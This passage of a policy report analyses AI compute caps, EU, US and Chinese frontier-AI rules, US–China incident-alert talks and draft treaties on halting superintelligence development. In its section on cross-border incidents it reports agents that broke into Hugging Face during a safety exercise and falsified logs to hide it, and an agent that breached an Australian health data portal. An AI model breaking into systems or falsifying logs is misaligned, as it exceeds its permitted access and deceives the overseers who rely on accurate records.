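Efficiency gains could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains affected the result more than all other inputs combined. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so it may overstate the risk under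 a strict cap. But automated researchers would run on the compute used to operate finished models, which a training cap does not limit.

### The European and American thresholds

Several governments have used training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, though none has yet capped it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. When negotiators settled on the number in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models thought to exceed it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30.

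The Act avoids some weaknesses of a simple cap. Its threshold covers compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, as well as for pre-training. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it, for instance because of its test results or number of users. Further training by other companies is only partly covered, because under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

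The Commission can change the threshold by a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The procedure is much like tacit acceptance in maritime treaties but several times faster, although the Commission also needs time to prepare the act. The July 2025 guidelines left the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

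It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as efficiency improves, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow. The compute used in those runs has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but a model that drops out of that group is no less dangerous than before.

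The US federal threshold was revoked before it went out of date. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, along with the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. The Commerce Department could update both thresholds. It proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The first model widely thought to have passed 10<sup>26</sup>, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month.

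### Measuring capability or the developer instead

A *capability threshold* applies to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Efficiency gains do not make it outdated, because it is defined by the abilities governments fear. But developers can fully test a model only after training at least part of it, which is late for a treaty meant to prevent such models from existing. Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

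Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. The same model may fail when given a plain question but succeed when given better tools or more computing time. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to look for the model's best performance. Foreign inspectors would therefore need to work with the model itself, which would reveal much more than counting chips does. Coe and Vaynman described this difficulty in arms control.

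Capability tests might be easier to accept as a signal that a compute cap needs revising. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their capability scale on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. The method also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration, so a treaty could use it to trigger a review, but probably not to change the cap automatically.

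A *developer threshold* applies to companies above a certain size, measured for example by revenue or research spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed one based on research spending for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in 2025. It would cover everything a large company does, including distillation and running finished models, so it would avoid most of the gaps in a training cap. But it would miss a small company that reached a dangerous capability while spending little, and efficiency gains make such companies more likely.

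Auditors can check a domestic company's spending, but a rival government could hide the same spending in a military budget or divide it among several institutions. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips. A treaty could use compute to decide where inspectors go and capability tests to decide what happens next. The parties would still have to agree on how much of a rival's model their inspectors may see.

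## National responses to frontier AI while international rules stay voluntary

The compute thresholds in European and American rules apply only within those jurisdictions, because no treaty sets a global one. In 2025 and 2026, models kept improving, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) began to enter outside computer systems. Governments could wait for common rules, relax their own, add new ones, or make agreements with a few other states. Because there was no binding international limit, relaxing rules in practice meant backing away from a declaration or weakening a domestic rule.

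### Declarations and an unratified convention

At Bletchley in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, in time for the next summit. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, dealt mostly with investment and access and produced no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that was largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

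Support for the declarations grew as their demands on developers weakened. The Seoul promise to set thresholds also lapsed quietly, because no government had to give notice that it was dropping the promise, as it would when leaving a treaty.

Some of the resistance came from states with no frontier developers. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the interviewer Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them the technology. She thinks governments are now closer to agreeing that they need to discuss safety.

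The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only one of these international texts written as a treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, which it had not received by the end of 2025. Ratification would change little for frontier training, because the convention does not cover national defence and sets no limit on what anyone may train.

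Several governments waited to legislate. Britain promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but two years later it had not introduced a bill. Australia drafted ten mandatory "guardrails" for risky uses of AI, then dropped them in December 2025 in favour of existing laws.

### Europe's new powers and its delay

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which had applied for a year without penalties. The Commission can now demand documents, test models directly or through outside experts, and order providers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have another year to comply. Most of the leading American developers had already signed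 a voluntary code on how to meet the duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Less than a week earlier, the EU had postponed another part of the same law. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Similar rules for AI inside regulated products move to August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay as part of a drive to cut costs for business, so competition was one reason for it. The technical standards that companies need to show compliance were also late, a problem that would have existed even without foreign competition.

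For frontier AI, the new powers matter more than the delay, because the duties for the most capable models stayed in place. But the powers are only four months old, so the Commission has had little time to show whether it would remove a popular American model from the market.

### The White House and the states

President Trump has insisted that regulation would inhibit American innovation and help China lead (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). After revoking Biden's reporting rules, he ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had been less willing to block such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing them.

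California's law took effect in January 2026. Its full requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. In August 2025 it banned AI therapy without a licensed professional, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

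The California law mainly requires disclosure. A company can broadly comply by publishing an undemanding plan and keeping to it, so the law is unlikely to slow anyone determined to train a more powerful model.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, but a company that kept its promise would have an outside auditor, which California does not require.

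Trump has been much firmer about where companies build. According to KJZZ, he said in November that the government would not let American companies build data centres abroad, and he announced penalties for those that try. This policy would keep computing power in the United States without limiting how much of it a company uses.

### Chinese rules

China has regulated AI services more closely than the United States has, but its rules mainly concern what those services show the public. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. They have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and rules on chatbots that imitate human companions followed in July 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises support for AI research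 and better oversight of AI safety.

The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. They therefore do little about the danger a compute cap would address, which arises while a developer trains and tests a powerful model internally. They also do little to slow Chinese developers relative to American ones, since most of the obligations begin when a service opens to users. The government also has a strong political interest in controlling what chatbots tell people, so the rules are poor evidence of how it would treat a limit on frontier training.

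### When an agent breaks in from abroad

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Both companies are American, so the United States could treat the case as a domestic matter. Australia could not do the same when it found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal used for Medicare, its public insurance scheme, because the developer was based abroad and subject to another country's laws.

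Australia said publicly what had happened. It had no AI treaty to invoke and no agreed procedure by which the United States had to warn it. Its other options under existing law are weaker than they may seem:

- Australian criminal law reaches computer offences committed from abroad if the results occur in Australia. But the basic offence of unauthorized access requires a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorized. If an agent picked the target itself, prosecutors may find no such person.
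- Under international law, a state does not generally answer for what a private company does unless the company acted on its instructions or under its control. In 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this applies to computer intrusions, and the United States would have had to know about the danger.

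Australia could also press OpenAI directly, since the company does business there, and Australian cyber agencies work closely with American ones. A country less friendly with the United States, or too small a market to matter to OpenAI, would have fewer ways to get an answer. It might also suspect that the intrusion was deliberate. A Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its network would have good reason to suspect American intelligence first.

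The first warning would usually have to come from the developer, and the reporting rules now in place differ a good deal:

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days; 5 days for a serious cyber breach |
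| China's rules on cyber incidents, since November 2025 | Operators of the affected network, to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

None of these rules requires anyone to inform a foreign government that an agent has entered its systems. California's would probably not have covered the Medicare case. It makes loss of control over a model reportable only if someone is injured or killed, although a separate provision covers models that deceive their developers in certain dangerous ways. The European code specifically mentions cyberattacks, but it is unclear whether it covers attacks on systems outside the Union.

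### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China tried to fill part of this gap in 2026. Talks on AI safety were among the main results of their May summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, in a discussion that excluded chip export controls. The two governments held their first AI dialogue at the same round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

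Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the arrangement in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two governments' closely matching statements. Both announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, a further meeting in the autumn, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither explains what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

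The experts VOA interviewed suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test but might well fail Chan's if the only harm was exposed data.

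A working channel would also require domestic measures. In Triolo's sequence, each government first makes its own companies report serious incidents, then agrees with the other on a threshold and assigns technical staff to handle the alerts. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement, which leaves the White House partly dependent on state laws that the Trump administration has threatened to challenge. Even with better reporting, a government might hesitate to send an alert because the details could reveal what its models can do or where its defences are weak, which is much the same problem that arms inspectors face.

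By mid-November the channel was still not operating. Communication depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A phone line between two leaders can be set up quickly, but it is of little use if nobody at either end can judge whether an alert is serious. Asia Society similarly expects the dialogue as a whole to produce only a channel unless capable agencies can follow up.

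### What Shenzhen produced

Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would use the meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

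Bessent described the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers more, but it rests on one side's description of a conversation. Nobody has said what makes an operation "major", so a drone that chooses its own target in a small attack could easily fall outside it.

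Trump sent mixed signals. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details or timetable, KJZZ reports. The announcement followed his party's losses in the midterm elections and a run of technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. These domestic problems may have influenced him as much as anything Xi offered.

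The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government is known to have announced a result. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it could suffer if those talks break down when the truce expires in January. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up.

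### Two more years in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have a longer history. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, raised the issue in 2013. Governments began discussing it the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on particularly inhumane weapons. The UN Secretary-General later asked for a binding agreement by 2026.

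More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 wanted binding rules adopted quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and every party had to agree (Mother Jones, 2026). The conference settled on two more years of work on proposals that may turn out to be optional, which could bring the total length of the talks to fourteen years.

The same treaty shows that consensus can work when no major army has much to lose. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any country had used them widely in war. Autonomous weapons are already too useful to armies for a similar consensus. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres of their flight.

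The states that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere. Canada started such a process for landmines in October 1996, after talks under the same convention had produced only modest restrictions, and governments signed a full ban fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they feared Russia. An autonomous weapons ban without the main producers would probably face similar pressure sooner, because its members would be giving up a weapon that their likely opponents were improving every year.

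Since the conference, China and the Netherlands have issued a joint statement backing multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The statement does not commit either country to give up any particular weapon.

China has also been gathering partners for its wider approach to AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) links that summer's meetings to a growing split between the United States and China. The American-led Pax Silica group concentrates on supply chains. Small groups like these can agree faster than 120 governments, but the United States and China have so far built separate ones,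 and the dialogue is the only arrangement they share.

### Whether competition loosens or tightens rules

Governments have adopted more AI rules, but these mostly require companies to disclose, assess and report, or regulate the services companies offer to the public. The EU gained new powers, two American states passed laws on frontier developers, and China kept adding rules. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 with safety duties for the largest models, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. These measures burden a leading developer much less than a limit on training would, so governments could adopt them without falling far behind a rival.

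Competition pushed governments towards looser regulation where a rule seemed likely to be more burdensome. Trump cited the race with China to argue against federal regulation, and the European Commission cited the burden on business to argue for delay. Competition also had the most influence on national policy in the United States, which has the strongest developers. California is a partial exception because it regulates companies based there, but a state government does not have to worry about the military balance with China.

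Harm may now be pushing governments toward tighter rules. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports, and even Trump has begun to speak of guardrails. No one can yet say how much the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches contributed to this shift, because they are so recent and their effects are hard to separate from those of elections, outages and a dispute over chips. There is even less evidence about China, because its government seldom explains why it adopts a rule or how strictly it applies one to its best developers. An order from a government to its own leading company to stop a training run while foreign competitors carried on would be a much clearer sign, but no government is publicly known to have given one.

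## How proposed AI agreements would be updated and left

A government could more easily stop its own leading AI company if it were sure that foreign companies had stopped too. Several researchers have drafted treaties meant to provide that assurance. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues published a far more detailed draft in November 2025, and in July 2026 Finke worked out how such an agreement might end. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but the later two set out what the parties would do as algorithms improved and what would happen if one of them wanted to leave.

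### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until developers can do it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and further training of existing models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Developers have already released the trained parameters of many models above the first limit, and nobody can recall them, but governments could use the second limit to stop people from improving them much.

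For a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to open its code and training data to inspection and use only methods on an approved list. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing.

Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to place it in a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The earlier estimate of five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of top speed. The drafters assume 50 per cent of top speed and 8-bit arithmetic, which alone halves the time.

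The drafters set the cap below the level they expected to be dangerous, to allow for better algorithms. They estimated that training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer who obeyed the cap could match that model after one year.

### Why the draft restricts research

This narrow margin is the main reason the draft limits research as well as compute. If algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough for the training the draft is meant to prevent. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

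Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors might get little warning of the next such invention. A quite different approach to AI might even succeed with so little compute that no cap would affect it.

The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The draft cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had developed it independently. American courts have never settled whether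 that is constitutional.

Scher and colleagues argue that the restrictions are feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they also estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and concede that a new approach might need only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Barnett's catalogue of past innovations also suggests that modest hardware can be enough, since about half of them would have been possible on eight H100s, and the draft leaves twice that number unmonitored. The approved list would help, because a developer could not openly use a secret discovery in a monitored run. The restrictions would probably slow the cap's loss of effectiveness a good deal without stopping it.

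### Who could change the cap

The parties would therefore still need to lower the cap from time to time. Under the draft, a technical body would test models trained below the cap to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now yields. Its power to act on the results depends on the version of the draft. MIRI first published a treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). There, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the text preliminary and says that the site's authors are not policy experts. The version described so far is the revised text in the appendix of the November 2025 paper. MIRI's *Article XIV*, from the website, has quite different voting rules.

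| | Website draft | Appendix to the November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Technical definitions, including the cap | Secretariat, with a majority of the Executive Council | Technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member; its head can make urgent changes at once, for 30 days |
| Amendments to the main text | All parties must accept; if the Council recommends the change, 90 days' silence counts as acceptance | Consensus of the Council, initially the United States and China |
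| Proposing an amendment | Any party, with the support of a third of the parties | The Council; other parties may only make recommendations |
| General review | Every three years | Every three years |

The website draft is closer to the ozone treaty, since no single Council member could block a lower cap. Its rule for amendments is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, under which an objection within 90 days sends a proposal to a vote. The website draft provides no further step after an objection, so one small country could apparently block an amendment by objecting.

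In the appendix, only Council members have a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is more flexible when fewer governments have to consent to changes, and that requiring consensus protects it from short-term pressure to relax the limits. The two powers would also be more likely to join if nobody could outvote them. The arrangement is worse for every other country, such as India or Britain, because two foreign governments could rewrite its obligations and its only remedy would be to leave.

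Using the power to make urgent changes, the head of the technical body could lower the cap in a day, which is faster than any procedure in the older treaties. But the lower cap would lapse after a month unless both Washington and Beijing approved it. The country with the better algorithms, which has the least reason to want a lower cap, could therefore restore the old one by withholding consent. The three-yearly reviews could not make up for this, because if algorithms improve 3x a year, a cap becomes 27 times too loose between conferences. The drafters say the interval may need to be shorter.

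### Twelve months' notice, without the chips

*Article XV* of MIRI's proposed agreement has essentially the same exit rule in the website and appendix versions; this paragraph follows the appendix's wording. A party may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, the formula used in the ABM Treaty, and must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help the others ensure that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI afterwards. It must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Even after that, other states could use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

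Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. An ordinary clause restores a state's freedom to act, but a state that left this agreement would have far less computing power than it had as a member. The drafters fear that one departure would lead other states to race, and they cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to keep its weapons programme.

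The rule might well deter a country that depends on imported chips. It is harder to imagine the United States or China dismantling its data centres to comply with a treaty it had decided to leave. A great power would have reason to skip the notice and stop complying, and the others would then lose the year of warning that the rule was meant to give them. The article also does not suspend the veto of a Council member that has given notice, so the departing power could block approval of the site chosen for its own chips.

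The drafters mention stronger measures that they left out. For example, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

### Five years, then new conditions

The MIRI draft has no end date. Finke is more concerned with how the parties would know they could safely raise the cap. None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly deal with states that want to leave early.

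Under Finke's proposal, the cap applies from the start and the agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organization proposes *relaxation conditions*, which developers or governments would have to meet before the parties raised the cap. The conditions must address catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI that escapes human control. The parties must agree on the conditions, and if they cannot do so within five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

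Finke would postpone setting the conditions for raising the cap because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. In one experiment Finke describes, researchers paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output, and in 3,000 hours no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had adopted the first test as its condition would have raised the cap too early. If the condition were an absence of accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

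Finke's proposal provides for raising the cap but not for lowering it. If efficiency improved 3x a year, a cap left unchanged for five years would become 243 times too loose. A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, which is in the range of the largest runs so far. The new organization would then have little left to relax. To prevent this, the proposal would need something like MIRI's research limits or regular reductions of the cap.

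The time limit also favours any party that wants the agreement to end, because that party could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase, though that again raises the question of who can outvote a great power. Companies that expected the agreement to end could also spend its last year preparing to expand, so the parties might have to restrict those preparations as well.

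### What a party gains while it waits to leave

Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. Four months is also the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, although companies plan at least 12 months for a gigawatt-scale one. If an outsider with enough chips for a training run at the cap started building, a party that gave four months' notice then would be free by the time the outsider was ready. With a year's notice, it could remain bound for eight months longer.

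Finke's period is based on the assumption that the parties can neither prevent nor foresee the outsider's growth. The MIRI draft is designed to do both, through monitored chip production and a presumption against exports to non-members, so it can allow a longer period if those controls work. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a strange precedent for omitting the clause, since any party could end it on two years' notice, as Japan did.

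A party can also use the notice period to prepare. Suppose it obeys the compute cap until the period ends, but its algorithms improve steadily at 3x a year. It keeps the improvements secret, and the other parties' algorithms don't improve. After four months, a training run at the cap would be equivalent to one using 3<sup>4/12</sup>, or about 1.4, times as much compute on the day it gave notice. After twelve months, the multiple would be 3. At 16x a year, the multiples would be about 2.5 and 16. All of them would be closer to 1 if the research limits held, and the leaver would gain nothing relative to the other parties if they improved equally fast.

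At 3x a year, these gains are small compared with the hundredfold increase the party could make once it left the agreement, by moving from a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to one of 10<sup>26</sup>. At the H100 speed used earlier (40 per cent of the 16-bit maximum), 100,000 chips would complete the larger run in about a month. A party that built a data centre during the notice period could start the run on its first day outside the agreement. It would then have the model five months after giving notice under Finke's rule, or thirteen months after under a one-year notice period. A longer period gives the remaining parties more time to respond, but it is worse for a party that is leaving because an outsider is about to overtake it. MIRI's requirement to give up the chips is meant to prevent the larger run entirely, so its effect depends heavily on whether a great power would obey it.

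### Chips that enforce the agreement

A party could also attempt a *breakout*, racing without notice to the forbidden capability before the others can respond. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine whether the chips could make this unattractive. Manufacturers would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor that monitors it. In a *verification-based* agreement, this processor proves to other parties what the chip has computed. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, it blocks forbidden work, such as training above a cap.

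With such chips, governments acting as approvers would electronically sign each new set of rules, which would expire after a fixed time. A chip without a current set would stop working or return to a restrictive basic set. Deadlock would therefore shut down or restrict the chips, whereas under the MIRI appendix it brings back the looser cap. This would give even the country with the best algorithms a reason to agree to new rules.

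The drawback is that one approver could threaten to shut down everyone's AI industry. The parties could let a smaller group extend the old rules, but then a few governments might publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This would reassure chip owners but would not suit a cap that has to fall.

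Their case that such an agreement could last uses a simple model of two rival powers. If both keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one cheats, the other finds out and an unrestricted race begins. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0. With probability D, the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. If the first to cheat has a chance q of winning a race that does not end in catastrophe, then cheating does not pay as long as

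W × (1 − D) × q < 1

In the paper's example, W is 1.5 and D is 10 per cent, so the agreement is stable if q is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. Cheating would be worthwhile only at odds of about three to one in the cheater's favour. The hardware is supposed to keep q low by exposing cheating early. If the other side finds out at once, the cheater has hardly any lead and q stays near 0.5.

The result is sensitive to the value of winning, W. If W is 2, the limit for q falls to 0.56. As Aarne and Petrie recognize, assuming that defeat is as bad as catastrophe makes the agreement look better than it should. If losing to a human rival were worth 0.3, for instance, the limit in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. Better algorithms would also lower the limit, because a cheater who needed fewer chips would be harder to detect and could build a longer lead.

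The model also shows why the leading country might refuse to join. A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning is above the limit of 74 per cent. It would prefer the agreement only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 per cent, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made cooperation more valuable.

Built-in rules are not necessarily more stable than verification. They should prevent a breakout while they work, but a government that found a flaw in the software might unlock many of its chips at once while its rival's chips stayed locked. Under verification alone, both sides keep usable chips and can respond quickly, but a sudden and dangerous race could follow if the agreement collapses.

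Either kind requires rivals to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own monitoring processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. They also suggest that inspectors randomly sample devices from production. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. None of this is ready yet. Scher and colleagues think the most relevant estimate for developing chips that could resist a capable state is two to five years, and they would rely on inspectors at the data centres until then.

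### The case against a treaty

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an AI treaty would be least stable when governments took AI most seriously. If Washington and Beijing both understood what superintelligence could do, they would see that a lead of a few months might bring lasting military dominance, and each would expect the other to break out of the treaty. In the model's terms, W would be very large.

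Scher and colleagues reply that nobody would win such a race, because nobody knows how to control the result. If so, D would also be large, and a large enough D makes cheating pointless whatever the chance of winning. With W at 1.5, D only has to exceed one third. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a government could control a superintelligence it had built. A treaty depends on both powers doubting this, because a government that trusted its own engineers to keep control would have a strong reason to cheat.

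In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of a sudden leap to superintelligence and expect AI to change society gradually. They argue that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power and leave society more fragile, and they would rather strengthen defences against misuse. The MIRI drafters answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them, and that even a successful defence may come too late. They also think the present course concentrates power more, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

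That last reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near. If it is far off, people would live with the draft's drawbacks for decades and get little in return. Two governments would decide what everyone else's researchers may study. The drawbacks that the drafters themselves list include lost benefits, losses to industry, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

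Other critics accept the danger but think a pause would make it worse. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that safety researchers learn by working with the newest models, and that progress would be abrupt after a pause because computing power would have accumulated during it. The proposals partly address these objections. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the cap, and lets the Council limit yearly chip production. Finke would raise the cap in steps, but this would not happen if the agreement collapsed.

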